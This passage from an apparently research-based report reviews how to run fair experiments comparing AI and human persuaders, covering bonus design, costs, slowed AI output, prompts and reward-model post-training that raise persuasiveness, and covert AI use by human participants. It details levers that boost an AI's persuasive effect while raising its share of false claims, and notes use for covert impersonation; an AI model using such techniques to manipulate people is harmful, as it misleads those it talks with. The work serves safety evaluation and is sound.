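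Finally, a baseline meant to represent the best human persuaders needs an update when someone finds stronger ones. If someone finds a brilliant negotiator, researchers have to test the AI against her before claiming that it beats the best humans. A claim that it beats working canvassers would need no new test.

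## Paying the persuaders

Researchers must decide how much to pay persuaders for succeeding, and by what rule. The word "incentivised" covers a wide range of rewards. Among the human groups that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, raising one's persuasive effect by a percentage point was worth anything from about 3p to more than £2 per conversation, by the calculations later in this section. Economists have studied for decades whether such differences change how well people perform, and the answer depends heavily on the task.

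### When pay improves performance

*The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that paid participants nothing, a little or a lot for doing well. Most often, pay had no effect on average performance, although higher pay usually reduced the variation in results. But pay often improved performance in judgement tasks where trying harder leads to better answers.

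Camerer and Hogarth explained this pattern with an analogy from the economics of production. Effort is like labour, knowledge and skill are like capital, and the task determines how the two combine. Payment can make people try harder during a half-hour experiment, but it can't give them skills that take years to acquire, so it helps little when skill limits performance.

In some tasks effort is nearly everything. DellaVigna and Pope asked online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes in *What Motivates Effort?* (2018), a study of nearly 10,000 people. Each pair of presses earned a point, and different groups received different rates of pay:

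| Bonus | Average points |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

A cent per 100 points raised output by a third, but paying ten times as much added only another 7%.

Incentives affect reasoning tasks very differently. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Enke and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that tend to produce predictable errors, such as ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. They offered some students nothing for a right answer, some a normal laboratory payment, and some a very large sum. The very large sums made students spend 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved slightly or not at all. The students evidently cared about the money but didn't know what to do differently.

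Persuasion probably falls somewhere between key-pressing and reasoning problems. A persuader who tries harder can read the other person's messages more carefully and type more, but she may not know which argument will work. After coaching from Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Coaching differs from pay, but a bonus that makes persuaders write longer messages could easily have just as small an effect.

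### Bonuses that are too small or too large

A small bonus can lead to worse performance than no bonus. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from an IQ test. Everyone received a fixed fee, and three of the four groups also earned money for each correct answer. The group with no bonus averaged about 28 correct answers. Students who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, then about 3 US cents, averaged 23. Those who earned 1 shekel or 3 shekels averaged about 35 and 34.

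Their other experiment is closer to persuasion. It sent 180 secondary school pupils from door to door in pairs to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1% of what they collected, paid from a separate fund, averaged about 154. Those promised 10% averaged about 219, which was still less than the unpaid pairs collected.

One explanation, which Gneezy and Rustichini favoured according to Dessi and Rustichini (2011), is that people infer from the payment rule what the activity is for. Without a bonus, a student assumes that the fee already covers doing her best. A bonus of 3 cents per answer suggests that each answer is worth that much, and she adjusts her effort to match. In *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior*, Gneezy, Meier and Rey-Biel (2011) argue more generally that incentives can change how people see a task, and that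 small ones may not be enough to offset this effect.

The finding does not hold everywhere. In the key-pressing experiment, even a cent per 1,000 points raised output by 24%. Online workers are used to tiny payments and may not read anything into them, whereas volunteers collecting for a charity might find them insulting. A low bonus is therefore probably less risky with Prolific workers than with debaters or professional fundraisers, who have other reasons to do well.

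The size of the bonus also matters less than the choice of participants, at least in the IQ test. Decision Science News quotes a reanalysis in which the median student got 24 answers right in the group paid a tenth of a shekel per answer, and 37 in the group paid a whole shekel. This 13-answer difference is the same as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles within the 1-shekel group. The best and worst students in that group were 34 answers apart.

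Very large rewards may also make performance worse. Ariely and colleagues tested this in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009) by running games of memory, creativity and motor skill in villages in India, where they could afford to offer sums that were large by local standards. Participants could earn up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, and 400 rupees was close to a month's spending for an average villager. The group offered the most did worst overall. In a related experiment with American students, higher stakes improved key-pressing but made adding up numbers worse, which suggests that pressure mainly harms performance on tasks that require thought.

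Nobody has shown that this happens to persuaders. A £1,000 prize is a lot of money to many online workers, but it is less than a month's living costs, and elite debaters are used to competing under pressure. A subtler risk for debaters is that a bonus weakens the motivation they already have. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (2023) reports an experiment with members of the public that tested whether this is more likely among people who are already keen, and the title sums up the advice. The best-paid human baseline is therefore not necessarily the strongest.

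### What the persuasion studies paid

Some studies of AI persuasion pay human persuaders nothing extra for success. Others pay a piece rate (an amount for each unit of success) or a tournament prize (based on a persuader's rank among the others).

Moore and colleagues paid their persuaders $15 an hour plus a piece rate of $1 for each person they talked into choosing the right proposal. The bonus averaged $0.55 per persuader. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) copied a familiar practice in finance and paid lay advisers a commission if an investor chose the provider the advisers had been told to promote.

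A piece rate can also depend on how far someone's opinion moves. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), persuaders earned $1 for every 20 percentage points by which they changed a partner's support for a proposition, up to $5. Judging by the instructions, only full steps of 20 seem to have counted, so a persuader who moved someone by 19 points would have earned nothing. This would give persuaders little reason to work on someone who might move by 10 points, even though human persuaders in the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had average effects of between 5 and 10 points.

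The quiz experiment paid persuaders £5 for about half an hour, with an extra £10 as a tournament prize for the most persuasive. Messages from participants suggested that they considered £10 a significant bonus. The experiment's original report, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), criticised earlier studies for paying human persuaders nothing or as little as $0.50 per success.

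Hackenburg and colleagues used what they describe as the same arrangement for their random laypeople, with £10 going to each of the top tenth. An average persuader's expected prize is therefore £1. The older piece rate of $0.50 per success could have paid more. A quiz persuader whose partner complied on six questions out of ten would have earned $3. The prize looks more generous because people notice the £10 and may not multiply it by their chance of winning.

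The other groups tested by Hackenburg and colleagues competed for a much larger pool. The four most persuasive people in each group received £1,000, £750, £500 and £250, or £2,500 in all. Dividing the pool by the number of persuaders gives the average prize per head:

| Human persuaders | Base pay per hour | Prizes | Average prize per head | Average bonus per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | £10 each for the top tenth | £1 | None |
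| 87 selected laypeople | £24 | £2,500 for the top four | £29 | About £8 |
| 19 canvassers | £140 | £2,500 for the top four | £132 | None |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | £2,500 for the top four | £45 | About £8.50 |
| 43 coached debaters | £30 | £2,500 for the top four | £58 | About £10 |

The canvassers had by far the highest hourly pay, but they received it whether or not they changed anyone's mind. For a conversation of median length (14 minutes), a canvasser earned almost £33 in base pay and a debater earned £7. The debater's bonus for the same conversation was larger than the base pay.

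### What one extra point was worth

Fixed pay gives persuaders no reason to try harder, so the useful figure is the reward for one extra point of persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues do not report this figure, but readers can estimate it from the pay rules.

They describe the bonus per conversation as £15 times the persuader's effectiveness relative to the AI. The simplest reading, with $E_P$ for the persuader's effect, is

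$$\text{bonus} = £15 \times \frac{E_P}{E_{AI}}$$

A persuader who matched the AI would get £15. With an AI effect of 13 points, each extra point earns £15/13, or about £1.15 per conversation.

This reading fits the actual payments fairly well, though its predictions are all somewhat high. It predicts average bonuses of £8.30 for selected laypeople, £9.60 for debaters and £11.20 for coached debaters, compared with reported averages of about £8, £8.50 and £10. Using 13.9 points for the AI, the estimate from the first two experiments alone, lowers the predictions to £7.80, £9 and £10.50 and the reward to £1.08 per point. The exact rule may involve other adjustments, but the reward for an extra point was probably a little over £1.

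Prizes are harder to convert because an extra point only improves the chance of winning, which depends on luck as well as skill. Suppose that all persuaders in a group are equally skilled and that the result of a single conversation has a standard deviation of 20 points, the invented figure from the tournament example in the previous section. A selected layperson held about 11 conversations, so her average score would have a standard deviation of about 6 points through luck alone. One extra point of real effect would therefore improve her chance of a prize only slightly, adding around £12 to her expected winnings, or £1.05 per conversation.

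The same calculation for the other groups gives the following approximate rewards for one extra point, per conversation:

| Human persuaders | From prizes | From the bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 3p | – | 3p |
| Selected laypeople | £1.05 | £1.15 | £2.20 |
| Canvassers | £1.60 | – | £1.60 |
| Elite debaters | £1.20 | £1.15 | £2.35 |
| Coached debaters | £1.25 | £1.15 | £2.40 |

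If conversations vary less than assumed, luck matters less and the prizes reward effort more, but no plausible figure for that variation would change the main contrast. Random laypeople, the baseline that most resembles earlier studies, could earn around a seventieth of what selected laypeople could for the same improvement. Spending ten extra minutes of effort per conversation to gain 2 points would have earned a random layperson about 6p. This is hardly a strong incentive, although some people presumably tried hard anyway out of pride or conscientiousness.

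### Risk and gaming

A piece rate gives every persuader the same incentive to improve, however well the others do, and is the easiest rule to understand. Its main weakness in persuasion research is that the persuadee controls the score. If persuadees lose no money by changing their rating, a persuader can write, "I get a dollar if you move your slider," and the persuadee may do it as a favour. This would raise the human average without any persuasion, making the AI look less persuasive than it is. Researchers can ban persuaders from mentioning their pay and search the transcripts for violations. The problem is smaller when persuadees lose money for a wrong answer, as in the quiz.

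A piece rate also affects which conversations get the most effort. A persuader who earns $1 for each success has no reason to keep going once her partner agrees, or if he clearly never will. Paying for each point that the partner's view moves avoids this, but people who already agree can't move as far, so persuaders may still put less effort into them.

Tournament prizes cost a fixed amount, which makes budgeting easy. They also put nearly all the risk on the persuaders, since 83 of the 87 selected laypeople were bound to win nothing from the £2,500 pool. Persuaders who decide they have no chance may stop trying. One advantage of Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment is that persuaders got no feedback on their performance, which made them less likely to reach that conclusion.

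More seriously, a prize for the top few rewards taking risks. Suppose a typical selected layperson has an effect of 7 points and her average score varies by 6 points through luck. Her chance of finishing in the top four is about 4.6%. If she switched to a confrontational style that delights some people and alienates others, her average effect might fall to 6 points and the variation rise to 8. Her chance of a prize would then rise to about 8.5%. The prize therefore gives her a reason to adopt a style that lowers her average effect, which is what the baseline is supposed to measure.

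Competitors who know each other can also agree to share the winnings. This is unlikely among strangers on Prolific, but elite debaters belong to a small international circuit and the canvassers worked for the same firm. If 19 canvassers agreed to split £2,500 equally, each would get about £132 whoever did best. There is no sign that this happened, but a per-conversation bonus is a useful safeguard because people have less reason to share it.

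Paying persuaders relative to the AI has much the same effect on effort as a piece rate, since no persuader can influence how well the AI does with other people. It also protects them from some bad luck. If a news story makes everybody harder to persuade about pensions, the human and AI effects should both fall, and the bonus need not change much. Persuaders also know that they are being measured against a machine, which competitive people may find motivating. But they can't calculate what an extra point is worth until they know how well the AI did. The ratio also becomes erratic when the AI has little effect. If the AI moved people by only 1 point, a persuader with an effect of 4 points would get £60 for a conversation, and a small error in measuring the AI would greatly change her pay.

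A sensible scheme for a demanding baseline combines a bonus for every point with a modest prize. The bonus gives everyone a reason to do well in each conversation, and the prize appeals to competitive people but is too small to make risky tactics worthwhile.

### Paying for every conversation or for one at random

Economists often have participants play several rounds and then pay them for one, drawn at random at the end. This stops early winnings from affecting later decisions and prevents participants from balancing a risky choice in one round with a safe choice in another. It also allows a larger payment for the round that counts.

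A researcher could pay a selected layperson with 11 conversations £1.15 per point in every conversation, or £12.65 per point in one drawn at random. The expected payment is the same, but with $n$ conversations of similar difficulty, paying for one at $n$ times the rate makes the standard deviation of the total $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, or 3.3 times in this example. A persuader could do well in ten conversations and earn nothing because the draw picked the eleventh, in which they scored no points.

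The usual reasons for accepting this risk are weak in persuasion experiments. Persuaders have little to balance across rounds, because they want to move each new partner as far as possible. They might relax after earning a lot, but without feedback they don't know how much they have earned. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no decline in effectiveness over successive conversations. Paying for every conversation is therefore the better default.

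How researchers combine the conversations also affects persuaders' incentives. Researchers normally can't charge a persuader whose partner moves the wrong way, so they set a minimum bonus of zero. If they apply this minimum to each conversation separately, persuaders keep their gains from lucky conversations and lose nothing for bad ones, which again rewards erratic tactics. Averaging a persuader's results before applying the minimum lets bad conversations offset good ones.

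### What an expert arm costs

The published figures allow a rough budget for the 56 elite debaters. It excludes practice conversations, time spent waiting for a partner, and payments to persuadees:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paid research on the issues | 56 debaters × 8 hours × £30 | £13,440 |
| Conversation bonuses | 56 debaters × £159 | £8,904 |
| Prizes | £1,000 + £750 + £500 + £250 | £2,500 |
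| Conversation time | 1,030 conversations × 14 minutes at £30 an hour | £7,210 |
| Total | | £32,054 |

This comes to about £31 per conversation. Waiting time could add a good deal to the cost, because persuaders had to be online before the software could match them with anyone. If debaters waited as long as they talked and received their hourly rate for waiting, the total would rise to more than £39,000.

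On the same basis, the canvassers cost about £34,000, nearly all of it hourly pay. The random laypeople cost about £3,200, or £3 per conversation, which helps explain why so many studies have relied on them.

Selected laypeople cost about £15,500, excluding the tournament used to find them. The tournament involved 9,475 conversations. At 14 minutes each and an assumed £12 an hour, these would have cost another £26,500 before prizes, bringing the total to about £42,000. A researcher who wants strong persuaders for a single experiment may therefore find it cheaper to hire debaters, who were also more persuasive. A tournament makes more sense for a laboratory that expects to test new AI systems regularly and can invite the winners back.

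Preparation is the largest item in the debaters' budget, and it is unclear how much it improved their results. Coaching is also hard to justify on cost. Two four-hour sessions for 43 debaters cost about £10,300 in wages, for an estimated gain of 1 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The expense is still reasonable if the purpose is to prevent the objection that the humans never had a proper chance, which critics could fairly have raised if the debaters had lost without preparing.

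### Why the five groups cannot show the effect of pay

The better-paid groups in these experiments were generally more persuasive, so it is tempting to conclude that incentives work. But their pay rose together with other advantages:

| Human persuaders | Reward for one extra point | Notice of the task | Paid research | Live practice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 3p | None | None | None | 4.7 points |
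| Selected laypeople | £2.20 | 4 days | None | 3 hours | 7.2 |
| Canvassers | £1.60 | 7 days | None | None | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | £2.35 | 21 days | 8 hours | 1.5 hours | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | £2.40 | About 6 weeks | 16 hours | 7 hours | 9.7 |

Better pay, natural talent or practice, alone or in combination, could explain the whole 2.5-point difference between random and selected laypeople.

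The debaters before and after coaching come closest to a controlled comparison, since the people and the pay rule stayed the same. This gives evidence about coaching and practice but not about pay. No two groups had similar people and preparation but different incentives.

If talent and practice did not make the selected laypeople worse, raising the incentive from 3p to £2.20 per point added at most about 2.5 points, give or take sampling error. The AI still led them by 5.6 points, which is evidence that its lead over ordinary people was not mainly due to their having no reason to try.

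The limit relies on an assumption about these particular bonuses, and larger ones might have a larger effect. The key-pressing results suggest that each increase in pay adds less effort than the last, while Ariely and colleagues give some reason to think that very high stakes would worsen performance. Both findings come from other tasks, so learning how pay affects persuaders requires varying their pay at random.

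### An experiment that randomises the bonus

A straightforward version would use one kind of persuader, such as online workers without special training, and assign each of them to one of three pay schemes. All would receive £12 an hour:

| Scheme | Bonus | Reward for one extra point per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | Nothing |
| Standard prize | £10 for the top tenth | About 3p |
| Expert incentive | £2.20 per point | £2.20 |

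The researchers should recruit everyone with the same advertisement and explain the bonus only after assigning people to pay schemes. Otherwise the higher bonus might attract more talented people, and the experiment would again mix the effect of pay with the effect of who signed up. They should record who drops out after learning their bonus, since people on the flat rate may be more likely to leave. Each persuader should then answer a few questions about the pay rule, because a bonus that she misunderstands can't motivate her properly.

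The researchers would randomly assign persuadees to talk with one of these persuaders, an AI system or a control partner. To calculate the expert bonus, they would take the average final rating of a persuader's partners, adjusted for their initial ratings, and subtract the control group's average. If persuaders have an average effect of 4.7 points and hold eight conversations each, the bonus would cost about £13 per conversation, with a minimum of zero for each persuader. Applying the minimum to each conversation instead would cost about £23, because conversations that went well by chance would earn a bonus, while those that went badly would no longer offset them.

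The debaters' coaching comparison gives a rough guide to how many conversations are needed. It had around 1,000 on each side, and its confidence interval was ±1.5 points. An experiment with similar precision would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.1 points between two pay schemes. That is about a quarter of the AI's lead over random laypeople, so the experiment could show whether low pay explains a substantial part of that lead.

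Paying persuaders for 1,000 conversations under each of the three schemes would cost roughly £21,000, less than the cost of the debater arm. Reliably detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 4,600 conversations per scheme. A researcher interested in such small effects could drop the standard prize, since its incentive is so close to zero that she would probably learn little from it. Paying persuaders under just the flat scheme and the expert incentive would still cost around £84,000.

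Randomising the bonus among experts is harder because there are so few of them. Splitting the debaters' 1,030 conversations between two schemes would leave about 515 in each, enough to detect a difference only if it is around 3 points or more. One alternative is to vary the bonus within each person, telling them before each conversation whether it pays the high or the low rate. This removes differences in skill between people from the comparison, but debaters could save their effort for the well-paid conversations. The measured effect would then combine extra effort at the high rate with reduced effort at the low one.

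Whichever group takes part, the researchers should also record how long persuaders spend on each message, how much they write and how many factual claims they make. If the expert incentive raises all of these but not the persuasive effect, then a lack of effort is not what limits the persuaders, and paying them more is unlikely to close the gap with the AI. If it changes none of them, the persuaders may already have been trying as hard as they could, or £2.20 a point may still be too little to make them try harder. Adding a group paid at a much higher rate could help distinguish between these two explanations.

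## Making the contest comparable

The AI system that beat elite debaters wrote more than five times as many words per message as they did and replied almost at once. Some readers will see these differences as an unfair advantage, and others as the main reason to use AI for persuasion. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which differences between AI and human persuaders to remove.

### What to hold equal

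A workable rule is to equalise whatever the experimenter supplies, and to leave alone whatever the AI would bring with it outside the laboratory.

| Condition | Same for both? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and side | Yes | Some positions are easier to argue than others |
| Facts about the task | Yes | Knowing the answer is an advantage unrelated to persuasion |
| Medium | Yes | Text, voice and video may favour different persuaders |
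| Limits on time and turns | Yes | A longer conversation gives more chances to persuade |
| Preparation | No | People need it, and a model needs only its instructions |
| Message length and speed | Depends on the claim | They are part of what the AI can do, but not part of its skill with words |

In the quiz experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues gave Claude and the human persuaders the same information and the same three-minute limit per question. Hackenburg and colleagues favoured the humans by letting the elite debaters vote on which policies to argue for, so the debaters could pick those on which they expected to be most persuasive. The AI argued for the same ten policies and was still more persuasive than human persuaders on every one, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

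Equal preparation time would favour the model, because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, while a debater may know little about a topic such as the two-child benefit cap until she reads up on it. It makes more sense to give people as much preparation as the budget allows.

The limit on turns should be the same for AI and human persuaders, but the number of turns taken can differ. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed up to ten turns, and persuadees could leave after the second. In the second experiment, conversations averaged 6.5 turns with the AI and 4.7 with coached debaters. Persuadees may have enjoyed talking to the AI more or tired of waiting for the debaters to type. Forcing everyone to take six turns would hide a real difference between the persuaders.

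### Slowing the AI down

Throughput is the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time. In the first attitude experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute including the time to read and think. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, with a delay of less than a second.

To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some persuadees in their second experiment to an AI limited to a debater's pace. They aimed for an average of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, close to the debaters' figures. The delay was easy to impose because the software could hold back each message for a randomly drawn time.

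Length was harder. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, as the quiz experiment also showed: Schoenegger and colleagues told Claude to be very concise, and it still wrote 70 words per question, against 14 for human persuaders. Some models in the debater experiment overshot their target and others undershot it. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on what it had written so far:

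$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $p_t$ is the share of the planned sample collected by day $t$, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average length so far, and $\ell_t$ is the length to request next. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample, and the goal is 51. The next target is

$$\ell_t = \frac{51 - 0.4 \times 60}{0.6} = 45$$

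If the model wrote exactly 45 words per message from then on, its final average would be 51. If it instead wrote 50 words per message over the next 30% of the sample, its running average would be about 55.7, and the target would fall to 40. Late corrections can be severe, since a model that still averaged 60 words after 85% of the sample would need a target of zero. The method also controls only the average, so a model's early messages may be much longer than its late ones.

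The AI ended up close to the debaters on both counts:

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay | Effect compared with unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |

When the AI's messages were limited in length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead). Pooling all three attitude experiments gives a smaller lead for the unconstrained AI, about 3 points. A computer randomly assigned persuadees to the two versions of the AI, so unless the AI's loss of persuasiveness was due to chance, the limits must have caused it.

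The experiment can't show which of the two limits mattered more, since the researchers imposed them together. Adding one AI that writes short messages instantly and another that writes long messages slowly would separate their effects. The limits also didn't equalise the total amount of text. Multiplying average message length by average turns gives about 350 words per conversation for the constrained AI and 280 for coached debaters.

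A tie with coached elite debaters is also a strong result for a slowed-down AI. The coached debaters were 5 points more persuasive than random laypeople, so an AI that writes at a debater's pace should still beat these ordinary online workers by about 5 points. Throughput may account for the AI's whole lead over the debaters, but it probably accounts for less than half of the AI's 8.2-point lead over laypeople, unless the laypeople typed much less than the debaters.

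### The number of factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think that throughput helps because it lets the AI make more factual claims. An automated system counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation for the unconstrained AI and 12 for the constrained one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The same measure limited to accurate claims accounted for 75%.

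Persuadees' ratings support the same conclusion. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its argument strength and of their own learning by nearly 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 to 7 points, and they found the slower AI more human.

The coached debaters' results don't fit this explanation well. They made 54% more claims after coaching, but that was only about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a total of about 4.6. The constrained AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. If each doubling of claims added about 2.6 points, as the comparison between the two AI versions suggests, the constrained AI should have led by more than 3. Similarly, when the researchers' own statistical model included the constrained AI, it estimated that humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims,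 though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

Debaters may therefore persuade more with each claim. Researchers also did not randomly assign the number of claims, and long, instant messages could persuade in other ways, such as by leaving persuadees less time to think of objections. There is good evidence that throughput gives the AI its lead over debaters, but the number of claims is only the most plausible explanation for this effect.

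### Choosing between the two comparisons

The unconstrained comparison measures the system as people would use it, since no campaign would make the AI wait a minute and a half before each reply. It is the right comparison for a threshold about harm, such as Google DeepMind's, and for asking whether a campaign could replace its staff. A developer could reasonably cite the 0.0 as evidence that its system falls below such a threshold only if the version it offered had the same limits.

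The constrained comparison comes closer to measuring skill per word, so it suits testing the claim that an AI understands people or chooses arguments better than the best humans. The evidence from the debaters does not support that claim. The constrained comparison also suits setting thresholds for covert impersonation, because a fraudster posing as a widower would arouse suspicion by sending 300 words in under a second.

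The same experiment estimates what a safeguard could achieve. If the result carried over, limiting a chatbot to short, slow messages in political conversations might reduce its persuasive effect by about 4 points. The limit would also make the chatbot worse for everyone else who used it to discuss politics, and it would not affect models that anyone can download and run without restrictions.

### A fair trial for the AI

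Poor instructions can make an AI seem less persuasive than it is, just as poor incentives can with people. Underestimating the AI is the worse error for a safety threshold, because it leads to false reassurance. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much the set-up matters in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues.

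The researchers tried eight prompts. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising its persuasive effect by 27% compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral reframing and on deep canvassing, a technique built around listening and personal stories, did worse than this basic instruction.

They also tested post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from a large body of text. One method trained models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. Another used a second model, called a reward model, to predict how each of at least 12 possible replies would change the persuadee's view, and sent the most promising one. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, but some forms did far more than others:

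| Change | Persuasive effect | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt | 8.3 to 10.6 points | 78% to 62% (newer GPT-4o) |
| Reward model, open-source models | +2.3 points, from 7.3 | −2.2 points |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open-source models | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

In the last row, OpenAI's own post-training changed the result by more than the 3.2 points the researchers estimated for a hundredfold increase in computing power. An evaluator who tests one version of a model therefore can't assume the next version with the same name will score the same.

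When the researchers combined the most persuasive conditions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The share of inaccurate claims rose from 16% to 30%. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of saying more, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

The debater experiments used the information prompt, which gave their AI a reasonably fair test. A reward model might have made the AI slightly more persuasive, though its average gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points. The information prompt would be less suitable for testing whether AI can get people to sign petitions. In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), groups that felt they had learned more changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85) but were no more likely to act (−0.16).

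Evaluators should choose the prompt in a pilot and measure its effect on new persuadees, for the same reason that tournament winners need a retest. They should also report accuracy in every arm, because a charity that has to tell the truth would learn little from the success of an inaccurate model. Some of the AI models that were tested against the debaters and canvassers were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

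### Keeping AI out of the human arm

Human persuaders have an obvious way to win a bonus, which is to let a chatbot write for them. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, used language models to summarise a text. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then tested remedies with 720 workers on Prolific. They asked some workers directly not to use language models, and made copying difficult for others. A program trained to recognise AI-written summaries gave these estimates of use:

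| | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking workers not to use AI models, combined with an obstacle to using them, cut use by nearly half. Asking workers afterwards whether they used one is unreliable. Of 31 workers whom the researchers caught by strong signs, such as finishing impossibly fast, only 11 admitted it. These figures are a poor guide to how many persuaders would cheat today, because they come from a task that models do easily and date from July 2023. Workers have since had three years to get used to better tools.

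Covert AI use in the human arm makes the AI's lead look smaller. If a share $c$ of that arm's conversations secretly come from an AI as persuasive as the one under test, a true gap of $G$ is measured as $(1-c)G$. At 16%, a true gap of 8.2 points would appear as 6.9.

Schoenegger and colleagues banned AI tools and web searches, with exclusion as the penalty. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting for everyone and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Someone could still retype a chatbot's answer from a phone, but copying 50 words each time would be tedious.

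These measures also handicap honest persuaders. A debater who has spent eight hours on research can't paste in a paragraph she prepared or draft her next point while her partner writes. Campaign staff who text voters can do both. The software therefore partly determines the debaters' 95 seconds per message and the pace imposed on the constrained AI. Disabling pasting also removes a clue. In an earlier test by Veselovsky and colleagues, the program flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had copied text, but only 9% of the rest.

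As one compromise, researchers could add a second human arm in which persuaders write a library of passages under supervision beforehand and can paste only from that library. If this closed much of the gap, the AI's advantage over a well-organised campaign would be smaller than its advantage over a debater starting from scratch.

### Running both arms at once

Identical rules don't make the arms comparable if they run in different months. A budget announcement could change how people respond to arguments about benefits, and a borrowed human arm, like the one in the DeepSeek follow-up, can't reflect that change. Hackenburg and colleagues opened their experiments for four hours a day and had human persuaders online at the same time as the AI models, so the software could assign each arriving persuadee at random.

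Live matching still treats the arms differently. An AI is always available, but a persuadee assigned to a human has to wait until one is free and may give up, so those who stay could be more patient than average. Hackenburg and colleagues found that neither the failed matches nor the longer wait changed the AI's lead. A researcher who can't rule out such effects could make persuadees in every arm wait equally long.

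### What persuadees know about their partner

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or an AI. They also did not ask them to guess, because most took part several times and the question could have affected later conversations. Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz takers knew their partner could be either, and the researchers asked them to guess at the end. Of those who had talked with Claude, 91% said their partner was an AI, as did 51% of those who had talked with a person.

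Among quiz takers with a human partner, those who believed they were talking to an AI complied about as often as those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the belief makes little difference, because the groups were small and the beliefs weren't randomly assigned. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The right choice again depends on the threshold. Not telling persuadees whether their partner is an AI suits a test of covert influence campaigns, while labelling the AI is better for testing a chatbot that people open knowingly. An experiment can cover both without lying to anyone if it tells a random half of persuadees in each arm whether their partner is a human or an AI, and tells the rest that it could be either. Comparing the halves would show how much disclosure reduces the effect of each kind of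 persuader.

### Paying people to mislead

The quiz followed economists' norm against deception, and all quiz takers consented, but persuaders paid to mislead them could still harm them.

A quiz taker who happened to get mostly deceptive questions was less likely to win the £10 accuracy bonus than one who got mostly truthful ones. Researchers could avoid this by ranking quiz takers only against others with the same number of deceptive questions.

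False beliefs are the more serious harm. After the quiz, Schoenegger and colleagues told participants who their partner had been and gave them the correct answers, except on the forecasting questions, whose answers nobody knew yet. That is probably enough to correct a mistake about the name of Darwin's ship. But in the follow-up, DeepSeek could also be assigned to argue for the false claim that Covid vaccines affect fertility. Seeing the correct answer may not undo the effect of a detailed argument, so researchers should ask the question again after the debriefing and give more help to anyone who still believes the false claim.

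Researchers have no correct answer to reveal when the topic is an opinion about policy, but they can correct false factual claims that persuaders made. Correcting them immediately conflicts with measuring how long persuasion lasts, because it might remove part of the effect, but waiting until the follow-up leaves people misinformed for months. A reasonable rule is to correct on the same day anything that could affect someone's health, money or vote, and to accept a less precise follow-up.

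Some persuaders will dislike deceiving a stranger for money, and researchers should let them leave with their basic pay. But if they leave, the human baseline will consist of people who don't mind lying, which suits a threshold about fraud but not one about ordinary people. The researchers should record how many leave and why.

Ethical limits can also make a comparison harder for outsiders to check. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, because transcripts often contain personal data and could be used to train more persuasive models.

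### Voice, video and face-to-face persuasion

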